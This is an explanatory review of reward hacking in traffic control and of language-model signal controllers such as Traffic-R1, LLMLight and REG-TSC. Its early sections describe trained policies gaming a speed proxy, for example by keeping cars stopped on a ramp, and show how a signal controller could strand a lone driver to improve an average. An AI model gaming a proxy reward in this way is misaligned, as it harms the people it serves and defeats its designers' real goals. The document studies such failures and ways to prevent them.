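The researchers scored each version by how often it rated a randomly chosen problematic network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. The two averaging versions scored 52.7% and 55.4%, and the third scored 71.4%. With 7 problematic and 16 acceptable networks, there are 112 pairs, so the weakest version ranked about 59 correctly and the best about 80.

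Even the best detector is hard to rely on. When the proxy was speed near the merge, it scored only 57.1% and the other two did better, so an engineer wouldn't have known in advance which to use. The approach is also limited because it measures how much a network differs from the trusted one, and a network that drives better would differ too.

A person watching the simulation would have noticed a car parked on the ramp, but human observation is a weaker safeguard in a city with thousands of junctions than in a single test.

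### Correlated proxies and a penalty for unusual behaviour

If the bad behaviour is hard to detect afterwards, one could try to prevent it during training. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) begins by arguing that a proxy looks reasonable because designers imagine ordinary behaviour and choose a measure that works for it. Among human drivers, high average speed goes with short commutes, because people hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely.

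They call a proxy correlated if its reward has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward in the situations that arise under some reference behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on such a proxy scores lower on the true reward than the reference behaviour does. In the traffic simulation, the reference behaviour comes from a network trained to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model.

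Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between the same two rewards, but the two results are compatible. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation on networks being trained on the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues measured it on human-like driving. The correlation depends on how the cars are driven, and training on the proxy changes how they are driven.

The remedy follows from the definitions. Training should raise the proxy while keeping the vehicles in situations that are common under the reference behaviour:

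score = proxy reward − λ × √χ²

χ² = Σ (new share² / reference share) − 1

A share is the fraction of time a policy spends in a given situation taking a given action, with earlier moments weighted more heavily. The theory sets λ at σ × √(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference behaviour. The penalty is larger when the proxy tracks the goal less closely.

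Suppose human-like drivers spend 1% of their time stopped on the ramp and, for simplicity, everything else they do falls into one category. A policy that is stopped 2% of the time has a √χ² of 0.1, and one that is stopped 50% of the time has 4.9. If the human-like drivers never stopped there, the penalty for stopping would be infinite.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true score must improve if the proxy's gain, measured in standard deviations, is larger than √(1 − r²) × √χ². With a correlation of 0.6, the first policy's gain has to exceed only 0.08 to ensure that improvement, while the second's has to exceed 3.9. The proof doesn't show that training will find a policy that meets this condition.

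The table gives the median true scores from five training runs. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Traffic policy | True score (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Reference driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Trained on the proxy, with the best penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true goal | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, training made traffic about 25 times worse than human-like driving by this measure. With it, training on the proxy achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement that training on the true goal did. An older type of penalty, which compares only the actions a policy takes and not the situations it ends up in, did nearly as well in traffic, at −1.29. The choice of penalty mattered more in the researchers' simulations of a pandemic and of blood glucose control, where the newer penalty improved on the reference behaviour but the older one brought no real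 improvement.

The results also depend on the strength of the penalty. In traffic, half the best strength still gave a good median score, but results varied enormously between runs. A quarter of the best strength gave a score of −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues found the best strength by comparing true scores. This is a serious weakness because designers normally use a proxy when they can't easily measure the true goal.

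### Preparing for the worst true goal

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) take a more pessimistic approach in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They assume a value for r and consider every possible true reward that has this correlation with the proxy under the reference behaviour. They then find the reward in this set that gives the current policy its lowest score, train the policy to raise that score, and repeat.

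They don't have to search through the rewards one at a time, because the worst score has a formula:

worst score = r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the policy's average gain on the proxy, in standard deviations. Suppose the policy that is stopped half the time raises the proxy by 2. With a correlation of 0.6, its worst score on the true goal is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × √(24.25 − 4) = −2.4. A policy that scores 2 standard deviations better than human driving on the proxy could therefore be 2.4 standard deviations worse on the true goal.

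The full set includes some very strange goals, such as one that depends almost entirely on a single rare situation. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a second version, in which they assume that the true goal is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between vehicles, and vary only the weights. This version is more realistic, but it gave less protection when the tests included a quantity missing from training.

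Neither version beat the earlier method, by Laidlaw and colleagues, on the true goal. The earlier method scored −666, the robust method −750, the weighted-sum version −675 and the reference driving −1,004. (These scores use a different scale from the table above.) The robust method did far better in the worst case, scoring −268 with an assumed correlation of 0.3, compared with about −51,300 for the earlier method at a matching penalty. It did somewhat worse on the designers' actual goal but protected against very bad results on other goals they might have had. That trade seems reasonable only if a city is unsure of its goals.

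The robust method's results depend heavily on the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and the robust method beat the reference driving only at 0.3 and 0.4. The earlier method beat it at seven of the nine matching penalties. Liu and colleagues picked 0.3 using worst-case scores, which doesn't require knowing the true goal. They report choosing the value the same way in their four other simulations, and each time the resulting policy beat the reference behaviour on the true goal.

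### Would a traffic signal do the same?

None of these experiments controlled a traffic light, so the possibility of a similar failure at a junction is an inference. A red light can hold a car back as effectively as a network that keeps the brake on. A signal controller could also exploit the same imbalance if the main road has many vehicles and the side street has few.

A reward based on average speed would have the same problem. Average delay can also fail in at least two ways, though it sounds safer because a long wait counts for more than a short one.

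Some systems might record a vehicle's delay only when it leaves the junction, in which case a controller could score better by never letting a driver out. If ten main-road drivers are delayed by 10 seconds each and a side-street driver never gets a green, the recorded average is 10 seconds. If the signal lets the side-street driver go after 60 seconds, and this raises the others' delay to 15 seconds each, the average is about 19 seconds.

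The other would remain even if the controller counted every second of waiting as it happened. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. In the traffic experiments of both Laidlaw and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, each step counts for 99% as much as the one before. If a step lasts one second, the total penalty for a car that waits forever is finite, at 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 vehicle-seconds.

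Suppose one car is waiting on a side street. To serve it, the signal has to stop the main road for 15 seconds: 5 to change, 5 of green for the side street and 5 to change back. If 0.6 vehicles per second arrive on the main road, and its two lanes together can release one vehicle per second, a queue of 9 builds up and takes another 22.5 seconds to clear. The total delay is about 169 vehicle-seconds, or 142 after the same discounting. Since 142 is more than 100, the best policy is to keep the car waiting. The result is the same a minute later, because the calculation doesn't include the time the driver has already waited.

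A second car on the side street would raise the penalty for waiting to 200, and both cars would get a green light. A lone driver on a quiet street is the one at risk of being stranded, and that driver's wait also has the least effect on any average. The max-pressure rule, which involves no training, can strand the same driver. Whether a language model such as Traffic-R1 would do so depends partly on the reward used to train it.

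The penalty for unusual behaviour could help here, with the city's existing signal timing as the reference. If drivers on side streets currently wait no longer than two minutes, a policy that made some of them wait ten would be heavily penalised. But the penalty would also help preserve any flaws in the existing timing. For example, a controller trained to stay close to the fixed-time plans in the Melbourne simulation would be penalised for shortening their very long waits for pedestrians.

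### What a maximum wait fixes

A simpler remedy is to limit the wait directly. The controller starts a timer when someone arrives at a red light, and if the timer reaches, say, 90 seconds, that person's phase must come next. Conventional actuated signals already do something similar when they limit how long a light can stay green once someone is waiting for a conflicting phase. A trained controller that chooses phases itself would need the rule added back.

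The limit should be enforced by ordinary code that is separate from the trained part of the system and can overrule it. If designers only include a penalty for breaking the limit in the reward, the controller can still break it whenever the main road is busy enough for the reward gained there to outweigh the penalty.

A hard limit removes the worst outcome, since nobody the system detects can wait forever. It doesn't require estimating a correlation or choosing a reference policy, and a resident can check it with a stopwatch. But the proxy still determines waits below the limit, so a controller with a 90-second maximum could make side-street traffic wait 89 seconds every time.

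The limit also has to be achievable. The junction in the earlier example serves approach A, approach B and a crossing in turn. The crossing needs 27 seconds, and each of the three phase changes takes 5. If nobody on approach B may wait more than 60 seconds for a green, approach A can have at most 60 − 27 − 15 = 18 seconds, which would clear 18 of its 40 cars. In heavy traffic, a strict limit for one group can lengthen the queue for another, and an ambulance that interrupts the sequence may make everyone wait longer than the limit.

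Laidlaw and colleagues' general objection to such constraints is that they move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints. The 60-second rule, for example, limits the time until the light turns green, but the 22 drivers left on approach A would have to sit through another red. Some people would wait far longer than 60 seconds even though the controller had kept to the rule. Limiting the time until each driver gets through would close that gap, but the system would have to track individual vehicles, and no setting could meet the limit once more cars arrived than the junction could handle.

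The timer also starts only when the system detects someone. A pedestrian who doesn't press the button, or a cyclist who doesn't trigger the detector, could wait indefinitely without the system breaking any limit.

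## Traffic-R1: a language model that chooses the green phase

Traffic-R1 is a small language model that picks the next green phase at a junction and writes out a reason for its choice. Zou, Yang and colleagues (*Traffic-R1*, 2025) started from Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it first on the decisions of traffic experts and then by trial and error in a simulator. The model has about 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which they say is few enough to run on a cheap chip at the roadside.

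The paper appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. In the abstract, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026) say that the model manages signals affecting over 55,000 drivers a day, has cut average queues by more than 5% and has halved operators' workload. Traffic-R1 controls the lights directly in the simulator but has a much more limited role on real streets.

### What the model receives

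Each prompt describes a four-way junction with four possible phases: through traffic or left turns, on either the east–west or the north–south road. For each phase, it lists how many vehicles are queuing and how many are approaching on three segments of road. In a sample prompt, three vehicles are queuing to go straight on the east–west road and four more are approaching. The prompt can also include an incident report, but the researchers left this out during training. The model writes its reasoning and then names one phase.

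### Learning from experts

The first stage of training used 3,000 traffic situations. For each one, a language model proposed a phase, the researchers checked it in a simulator, and two of the eleven traffic experts involved reviewed it. If the experts rejected the proposal, they supplied the correct phase. The researchers kept only the final choices, without any reasons, so that Traffic-R1 would develop its own reasoning.

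This takes less work than asking experts to decide from scratch, but it may bias their answers towards the model's. An expert who sees a plausible phase already filled in has less reason to consider others.

Traffic-R1 earned a reward for naming exactly the phase the experts had settled on, and another for laying out its answer in the required format. The training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares the answers with one another:

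advantage of an answer = its reward − the average reward of its group

Suppose the experts chose the green phase for east–west through traffic, and the reward is 0.9 for the right phase and 0.1 for the right format. The model writes four answers, and their average reward is 0.525.

| Answer | Phase | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | East–west through | Right | 1.0 | +0.475 |
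| 2 | North–south through | Right | 0.1 | −0.425 |
| 3 | East–west through | Right | 1.0 | +0.475 |
| 4 | North–south left | Wrong | 0 | −0.525 |

Training makes answers 1 and 3 more likely and answers 2 and 4 less likely. To keep each change small, the method gives no further credit once an answer's probability has moved by a set percentage, and it penalises the model for moving far from an earlier copy of itself. If all four answers had matched the experts, every advantage would be zero and the model would have learned nothing from that situation.

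The reward is the same for a near tie between two queues as for an obvious choice, so the model learns which phase the experts picked but not how close the decision was. The reward also doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning. *ProcessLight* (2026) points out that a correct final choice can therefore reinforce the incorrect steps before it.

### Learning in a simulator

The experts' answers each concerned a single decision. To teach the model about longer sequences, Zou and colleagues put it in charge of a simulated grid of 16 junctions, four by four, with 300 metres of road between neighbours and up to 8,000 vehicles in an hour. The reward depends on the average queue and the waiting time that result from a whole series of decisions. The researchers divide it equally:

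reward per decision = reward for the whole run / number of decisions

Suppose the model makes 100 decisions in each of two runs, and the runs score −2,000 and −3,000. Each decision gets −20 in the better run and −30 in the worse one. The average is −25, so every decision in the better run has an advantage of +5, including any bad ones.

Over many runs, training should still favor good decisions, because they appear more often in the runs that score well. But a mistake that harms only one person barely changes the score. Ten extra minutes for one driver add less than a tenth of a second to the average across 8,000 vehicles. This reward therefore does little to prevent the kind of proxy error that leaves a lone car stranded on a side street.

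### Messages between junctions

Neighbouring junctions can also send each other written messages. In most simulations, all the junctions choose at the same time, so a message would arrive after its recipient had chosen. Zou and colleagues instead divide the junctions into two groups, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. The black junctions choose first and can message white neighbours up to 2 kilometres away. The white junctions read these messages before choosing, and can reply before the black ones choose again.

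For example, a message might warn that heavy southbound traffic is coming from the junction to the north. Each message lasts only one exchange, so news of an ambulance three junctions away arrives only if the models along the route pass it on.

### Results in simulation

Zou and colleagues tested the finished model on five traffic recordings from China, three from Jinan (12 junctions) and two from Hangzhou (16 junctions). Each chosen phase stayed green for 15 seconds, followed by 5 seconds to change. The table shows average journey times in seconds. Advanced-CoLight is a reinforcement-learning controller, which the researchers trained once on the same simulated grid as Traffic-R1 and once on the test recordings.

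| Controller | Jinan 1 | Jinan 2 | Jinan 3 | Hangzhou 1 | Hangzhou 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-R1 | 270 | 240 | 238 | 278 | 324 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 272 | 245 | 244 | 281 | 326 |
| GPT-4o | 282 | 260 | 259 | 280 | 325 |
| Max-pressure | 274 | 246 | 246 | 290 | 350 |
| Advanced-CoLight, trained on the grid | 347 | 346 | 343 | 485 | 523 |
| Advanced-CoLight, trained on the recordings | 247 | 236 | 243 | 285 | 323 |
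| Fixed-time | 453 | 370 | 385 | 498 | 409 |

Traffic-R1 beat max-pressure, a formula that needs no training, on every recording, though only by 1.5% to 7%. The difference in average waiting time was larger, from 5% to 51%.

In the researchers' own results, Advanced-CoLight had shorter journeys than Traffic-R1 on three of the five recordings, although they also say that Traffic-R1 beat every controller trained on them. Advanced-CoLight had the advantage of practising on the same traffic, and it's impressive that Traffic-R1 came so close without that practice. But a city that can train a controller on its own streets might do better with Advanced-CoLight.

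The two rows for Advanced-CoLight also look odd. The unrounded figures in each column differ by a whole number of seconds (247.31 and 347.31, for example). The same is true of 24 of the 25 pairs of journey times that Zou and colleagues report for five reinforcement-learning controllers. The last two digits of two separate results would match by chance only about once in a hundred times. There may be an innocent explanation, but until someone provides it, the comparison with controllers trained on the grid deserves little weight.

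Llama 3.3, a larger language model with no special training for traffic signals, produced journey times within about 2% of Traffic-R1's. *OracleTSC*, a paper on another signal-control model, says that existing methods for this kind of training are unstable and improve little on pretrained models. The main benefit of training Traffic-R1 may be that it allows a small model to roughly match one more than 20 times as large.

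### Incidents and emergency vehicles

To test how models handle unusual situations, the researchers condensed traffic department records into 200 short incident reports and used the traffic managers' responses as the answer key. Some larger general-purpose models did better than Traffic-R1 on incidents at the junction itself.

The reasons for some of the priority judgments in the answer key are hard to reconstruct. When an accident has caused congestion in the eastbound lane, the correct response is a green light for east–west traffic, but when vehicles have spun out in the westbound lane, it is a green light for north–south traffic. Perhaps traffic could still move in the eastbound lane while the westbound lane was blocked, but the reports don't specify. In another example, where a school is about to let out and the report doesn't mention children who walk home, the correct response favours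 the road that parents will use to collect their children.

Zou and colleagues tested emergency vehicles by altering one of the Hangzhou recordings so that they made up 5% of the traffic, or about 150 an hour, one every 24 seconds. The test can show how well the junctions coordinate under constant demand, but an ambulance on a real street is a rare interruption.

In one sample answer, the model gives an ambulance the green although 20 vehicles are waiting on another approach. In another, many students want to cross from north to south, and the model picks the north–south through phase, a vehicle phase that it labels a pedestrian crossing. Stopping east–west traffic would help the students, but cars in this simulation may turn right at any time, and the green lasts only 15 seconds, while crossing an 80-foot road takes 27. The students might therefore not get across safely, even though the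 model's written reason sounds considerate.

### Where its priorities come from

In ordinary traffic, Traffic-R1 mostly favours long queues. For example, in one answer it gives green to east–west traffic because 18 vehicles are queuing there and 13 more are approaching. Both stages of training probably strengthened this tendency. But the general-purpose models performed similarly without that training, so the pretrained model may already have favoured long queues, especially when a prompt listed little else.

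The researchers left incident reports out of training, so the model did not learn to put an ambulance ahead of 20 cars from the experts or the reward. It presumably learned this from the text used to train Qwen2.5. Most people would agree with that ranking, but the same text would also influence less familiar choices, such as whether a full tram should wait for a funeral procession. No traffic agency selected the text with such questions in mind.

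The prompt counts only vehicles in lanes, and the simulator measures only vehicles' queues and waits, so neither the regular input nor the reward counts pedestrians, cyclists or bus passengers separately. People at a crossing would appear only if someone wrote an incident report about them.

The sample prompt doesn't include waiting times either, so the model can't distinguish a driver who has been at a red light for ten minutes from one who has just arrived. The reward in the simulator penalises waiting, but without waiting times the model can't limit any one person's wait, so a city would still need the separate timer described earlier.

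### Ten junctions in a Chinese city

Zou and colleagues say that the traffic authority of an unnamed "Tier-1" city uses Traffic-R1 on its official platform. The label usually means Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou or Shenzhen. The system covers ten connected junctions, 600 to 800 metres apart, in a central business district. Roadside cameras and radar count the vehicles and measure their distance from the junction.

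For routine traffic, Traffic-R1 drafts signal plans a day ahead, using a separate program's forecast based on 30 days of data. Each plan takes effect only after experts at the traffic authority review and approve it. The model can also make immediate adjustments during an incident, under expert supervision. The researchers explain that regulation and safety requirements rule out direct, fully online control.

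"Manages signals" therefore overstates what Traffic-R1 does. On an ordinary day, it is an advisory tool for staff, much like Chat2SPaT, except that it proposes the timings itself instead of translating an engineer's instructions. During incidents it comes closer to controlling signals directly, but the researchers don't report separate results for that use. Human review also lets the authority correct the model's priorities, though a reviewer would have to notice that a plan was unfair to people missing from the data.

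The field test lasted six weeks. Human operators ran the signals one week and Traffic-R1 the next, and the researchers recorded results on weekdays from 16:00 to 19:30, excluding public holidays.

| Measure | Manual control | Traffic-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | −9.3% |
| Maximum queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | −4.4% |
| Staff time per day (hours) | over 2 | over 0.5 | about −75% |

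These figures are better than those in the abstract, which reports a reduction of more than 5% in average queues and a halving of workload. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The abstract gives the figure of 55,000 as drivers, while the appendix gives it as vehicles. In either case, it measures how much traffic uses the junctions, not how many people saved time.

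Alternating weeks is a sensible design because it stops a gradual change in traffic from favouring one method. But each method had at most 15 evenings, and the table doesn't show how much the results varied between evenings. Rain or one large event could account for part of a difference of three vehicles.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the language model itself contributed, because Traffic-R1 came with a forecasting program and the alternative was manual control. Max-pressure performed similarly in simulation and might have done as well with the same forecasts. Three of the paper's seven authors list PCITECH, a technology company, as an affiliation, so an independent test would be more convincing.

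The city did make one decision in favour of pedestrians, through regulations that require a pedestrian phase at these junctions during the morning and evening peaks. Zou and colleagues had to add this phase to the model's plans, and they describe it as a constraint that makes efficient timing harder. The rule guarantees pedestrians a turn whatever the model has learned, but the field test didn't measure how long they waited for it.

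### LLMLight and CoLLMLight

Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023) had already put language models in direct control of simulated signals in *LLMLight*, and believed they were the first to do so. Part of their priority rule is easy to read because they instructed the model in the prompt to favour lanes with long queues and pay less attention to vehicles farther away.

They also trained their own model, LightGPT. They recorded GPT-4's choices and reasons in a simulator, then scored the choices with a separate network that predicted future rewards, such as shorter queues. LightGPT learned from GPT-4's explanations, but only in the examples where GPT-4 had picked the phase with the highest score.

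Zou and colleagues' main argument for using human experts is that a language model trained to imitate a reinforcement-learning controller inherits the controller's limits and narrow aims. But their second stage rewards short queues and short waits, which brings back the kind of aim the experts were supposed to improve on.

Another weakness of LLMLight is that each junction acts alone, so releasing the longest queue at one junction can block the next. *CoLLMLight* (Yuan, Lai and Liu, 2026) addresses this with a model that runs a slower analysis of the junction and its neighbours in the background. To choose each phase quickly, the model combines the latest analysis with the current traffic. This quick decision takes about a second, compared with 3.6 seconds for LLMLight in the same test.

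| Model | Regular traffic information | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| LLMLight with LightGPT | Queuing and approaching vehicles at one junction | Choices that shorten future queues |
| CoLLMLight | Queuing and moving vehicles, average waits and lane occupancy, including at neighbouring junctions | The phase that leads to the shortest average queue |
| Traffic-R1 | Queuing and approaching vehicles at one junction, plus messages from neighbours | Experts' choices, then short queues and waits |

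Cooperation helped most in the largest network. In a simulation of 196 junctions in Manhattan, the average journey took 1,000 seconds with CoLLMLight, 1,187 with LLMLight and 1,223 with max-pressure. Without the background analysis, CoLLMLight's time rose to 1,155. In Jinan, the analysis made almost no difference, and CoLLMLight and LLMLight were within a second of each other. Journeys in Manhattan took only about 3% longer when information from a neighbouring junction failed to arrive half the time.

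These results don't show whether CoLLMLight or Traffic-R1 is better. CoLLMLight's tests used 30-second greens, while Traffic-R1's used 15-second greens. Zou and colleagues tested a version of CoLLMLight under their own conditions, and it did worse than Traffic-R1 on all five recordings and worse than LLMLight on two, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that CoLLMLight did better than LLMLight on every network. Each team's model did best in that team's own tests, which is common when developers retrain and run their competitors' systems.

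The newer *DGLight* (2026) also uses GRPO, but with guidance from a reinforcement-learning network. Other designs run the signals with a conventional controller and use a language model only during incidents.

### How strong is the evidence across transport?

*Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews language models and related systems in traffic control, self-driving vehicles, planning and other areas of transport. It covers work released from January 2023 to 3 August 2026. The reviewers grouped papers about the same system into one study family, which gave 42 families. They gave each family separate ratings for what its system could do and how realistically its developers had tested it.

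| Capability | Role of the AI system |
|---|---|
| C0 | Interprets or predicts, without taking part in a decision |
| C1 | Recommends something that a person or another system carries out |
| C2 | Carries out a limited action |
| C3 | Receives the results of an action and changes a later decision because of them |

| Validation | Most realistic test |
|---|---|
| E0 | No test of the task |
| E1 | Fixed or recorded data |
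| E2 | A simulation that responds to the system |
| E3 | A controlled trial in the real world |
| E4 | Sustained routine use, with monitoring and records of incidents |

Fourteen families reached C3, but 13 of these had been tested only in simulation. The other, a self-driving system, had a controlled real-world trial. None reached E4, and none of the 42 provided substantial evidence about how its system copes with failures and unusual conditions.

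Only four families dealt with signal control or public operations such as transit information. One was LLMLight, at C3 and E2. None of the four had a controlled real-world trial, and none of their comparisons cleanly separated the language model's contribution from that of the rest of the system.

Sabir and colleagues' review doesn't mention Traffic-R1 or CoLLMLight in its main text or reference list, although both had been public for about a year or more. The review required systems to combine different kinds of transport evidence, but LLMLight qualified with little more than vehicle counts, so this requirement doesn't obviously explain the omission. Sabir and colleagues acknowledge that their search relied on public reports in English and probably missed private industrial tests. They rated the studies through a single process, with help from AI tools and no independent second team. Their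 finding that no system had reached sustained deployment therefore neither confirms nor refutes what Zou and colleagues claim.

On the same scales, Traffic-R1 probably rates C3 and E2 in simulation, like LLMLight, because it repeatedly chooses a phase and then responds to the new queues. On the street, it drafts routine plans for people to approve, which is C1. The six-week trial looks like E3, and E4 would require longer results and records of monitoring and of how staff handled incidents. The real-world evidence therefore mostly concerns Traffic-R1 as an adviser, while the evidence for it as a direct controller comes from simulation.

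Sabir and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour. Language models would interpret reports, explain options and coordinate other software. Verified controllers would handle timing and safety limits, and accountable people would keep the final authority. They would first restrict language models to reading data and giving advice, and expand that role only after supervised trials had shown a benefit. To measure that benefit, they propose testing a conventional controller alone, a language model alone, and the two together both with and without independent safety checks.

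A supervised trial is a small burden on a city compared with a bad signal plan at a busy junction, and the Traffic-R1 trial suggests that useful work is possible with people still in charge. One could object that requiring such trials holds a new technology to a standard that existing controllers never had to meet. A lack of evidence isn't proof of failure, as the reviewers accept, and models have improved since many of these studies, but a trial would still be a small precaution against a bad plan.

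The recommendation is more convincing on safety than on priorities, because a controller can pass every safety check and still have a poor priority rule.

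## Accidents and ambulances: how language models rank urgent claims

After a crash, ordinary signal control can make congestion worse. As the queue behind the wreck grows, a controller that favours long queues gives it more green time, which the blocked vehicles cannot use. The usual remedy is to send a police officer to run the junction by hand, which takes time. An ambulance creates a different problem because its priority depends on the purpose of its trip, which a vehicle count does not record.

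Researchers have tried language models in two roles. Virtual Traffic Police uses one as a supervisor that reads incident reports. REG-TSC uses them to control traffic signals directly, and they reason at greater length when an emergency vehicle is approaching. The evidence for both comes from their developers' simulations.

### Virtual Traffic Police: new settings for a conventional controller

Wei, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Virtual Traffic Police*, give three reasons for not letting a language model control traffic lights directly. Replacing a city's equipment is expensive, language models respond too slowly for signal decisions that are due within a second, and they sometimes produce false information. In their system, the model therefore only sets a number for each lane, and a conventional controller uses these numbers when it chooses the signal phases.

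The number stands for the lane's saturation flow, which the max-pressure rule multiplies by the queue difference. Wei and colleagues tested their system with max-pressure and with a predictive controller. The predictive controller calculates how the queues would develop under different signal timings, picks the timing that minimizes a measure such as total delay, carries out the first step, then predicts again.

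A part of the system called the generator proposes the numbers. It receives a description of the junction, the time, place and type of the incident, and some relevant past cases. Its instructions break the task into steps, from working out which lanes are affected to choosing a value for each.

The past cases come from a database. Each entry links an incident to its effect on traffic, and that effect to the right change in settings. The system searches first for similar incidents and then for cases with similar effects, since a crash and a burst pipe may both close a lane.

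Another call to the language model, the verifier, then checks whether the estimated effect on capacity makes sense, whether the change in settings is large enough, and whether the generator changed the right lanes. The verdict and the reasons for it go into the database with the new case.

The verifier offers limited protection. In the published algorithm, the controller applies the new settings even if they fail verification, so detecting a failure can only help with later incidents. The lane check also relies on the language model to identify the affected lanes, so it could miss an error if the model misread the report.

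### One closed lane, step by step

In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, roadworks close a lane on the western approach. The system retrieves two past cases, which include the guidance that flow in a closed lane drops to zero and that the setting should be 0. The generator then outputs 0. Its output was 0.5 without the past cases, and 0.7 without both the past cases and the step-by-step instructions.

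In the earlier max-pressure example, the east–west phase won by 5.5 to 4.0, and 3.5 of that 5.5 came from eastbound traffic, which arrives from the west. Suppose the roadworks close the only eastbound lane, and a setting of 1 means normal flow.

| Setting for the closed lane | East–west pressure, 7 vehicles queuing eastbound | East–west pressure, 15 vehicles queuing eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 | 9.5 |
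| 0.7 | 4.45 | 7.25 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 5.75 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At a setting of 0.7, the east–west phase still gets priority, and the eastbound green is wasted. At 0.5, the signal gives priority to the right phase at first but switches back once nine vehicles are stuck behind the roadworks. Only a setting of 0 stops the stuck vehicles from gaining green time.

For an ambulance, the system has to do the reverse and raise the lane's capacity, because under the verifier's instructions capacity should increase when a lane has priority. But an ambulance doesn't make its lane drain any faster, so the number becomes a priority weight instead of a description of the road. In the example before the roadworks, an ambulance in the northbound lane would get the next green only if the language model raised that lane's setting above 1.75. If the road ahead of the ambulance held a longer queue than the road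 behind it, the queue difference would be negative, and raising the setting would make a green light less likely. Wei and colleagues simulated a single isolated junction, where this problem may never have arisen.

### How well it worked

The simulations covered an hour of the morning peak and used DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o as the language models. The database began with six past cases, of which three were crashes and three were roadworks. The table shows average delay per vehicle in heavy traffic. A range means the two models gave different results.

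| Incident | Controller | Controller alone (s) | With language model, no past cases (s) | Full system (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Max-pressure | 306 | 263 | 232 |
| Crash | Predictive | 216 | 190 | 185 |
| Roadworks | Max-pressure | 140 | 139 | 135 |
| Roadworks | Predictive | 136 | 127–137 | 122 |

The crash blocked a whole approach, and the full system cut delay by 24% under the max-pressure controller. For roadworks under the same controller, it cut delay by only 4%. In moderate traffic under the predictive controller, the language model without past cases raised roadworks delays from 55 seconds to as much as 60.

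The researchers also tested two kinds of event missing from the database, ambulances and elderly pedestrians who walk at 0.7 metres per second. They ran the full system twice on each, so the second attempt could use the verifier's comments on the first. These are the results in heavy traffic with max-pressure.

| Version | Ambulance delay, DeepSeek-V3 / GPT-4o (s) | Elderly pedestrians who crossed during the green, DeepSeek-V3 / GPT-4o |
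|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 98 | 30% |
| Language model without steps or past cases | 65 / 72 | 4% / 16% |
| Full system, first attempt | 5 / 71 | 84% / 98% |
| Full system, second attempt | 0 / 6 | 99% / 99% |

Without step-by-step instructions, the language model left elderly pedestrians much worse off than the controller did by itself. The full system was also unreliable on its first attempt. With DeepSeek-V3 and the predictive controller, only 40% of elderly pedestrians got across in time. On a real street, that first attempt would affect real people. The second attempt repeated the same event, so it doesn't show whether the system can apply what it learned to a different event.

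The conventional controller in these tests also had no pre-emption. The results therefore show that a language model can achieve something like pre-emption from a written report, but not that it outperforms pre-emption. Wei and colleagues didn't report how the ambulances' priority affected other traffic. Slow walkers may not need a language model, because a longer minimum green would help them every time they cross. The junction's current minimum of 30 seconds assumes a walking speed of 1.3 metres per second, which allows up to 39 metres, but someone walking at 0.7 metres per second covers only 21 metres in that time.

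A newer design divides the work in a similar way. Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, use a language model to turn written emergency instructions into a list of priorities for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. If the language model fails, the controller carries on without it. Staff can also check a list of priorities more easily than a paragraph of reasoning.

### REG-TSC: more reasoning for emergency vehicles

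In REG-TSC, the language model chooses the signal phase itself. *Retrieval Augmented Generation-Enhanced Distributed LLM Agents for Generalizable Traffic Signal Control* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which gives each junction an agent based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In ordinary traffic, the agent writes a decision and a short explanation. When an emergency vehicle is at the junction or due to pass through it, the agent also receives the vehicle's position, speed and route, plus advice from past cases. It analyses the situation, predicts when the vehicle will arrive and how long the queues will be, and then picks a phase.

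The advice comes from raw cases that record the traffic before and after an expert's decision. Another model, GPT-4o Mini, reviews these cases beforehand and condenses them into short rules, each with a condition, a recommended action and an intended effect. During an emergency, GPT-4o Mini writes a query that summarizes the situation, and the system retrieves the rule that matches it best.

In a sample case, an ambulance is 276.8 metres from the junction and travelling at 17.4 metres per second, so it will arrive in 15.9 seconds. Five vehicles are queuing in its lane. The agent follows the retrieved rule's recommendation to switch promptly to that lane's phase to clear the queue.

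If each queuing vehicle takes two seconds to leave and the signal takes five to change phase, the agent has about one second to decide. On one of the test networks, decisions took 4.07 seconds on average, so the ambulance might be delayed by about three seconds unless the agent started preparing while the ambulance was still a junction or two away. The planned route makes this possible.

The prompt ranks emergency vehicles above everyone else and requires that lanes which have waited too long eventually get a turn. It has no rule for which of two emergency vehicles should go first, and the sample prompt doesn't mention pedestrians.

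Training had two stages. GPT-4o Mini first controlled simulated signals, and the agent learned to imitate the decisions that led to good results. The agent then practised on several types of junction, including roundabouts, with extra practice on the types where it scored worst. The reward for each decision was:

reward = 5 × (queue before − queue after) / queue after + (5 − w) / (w + 1)

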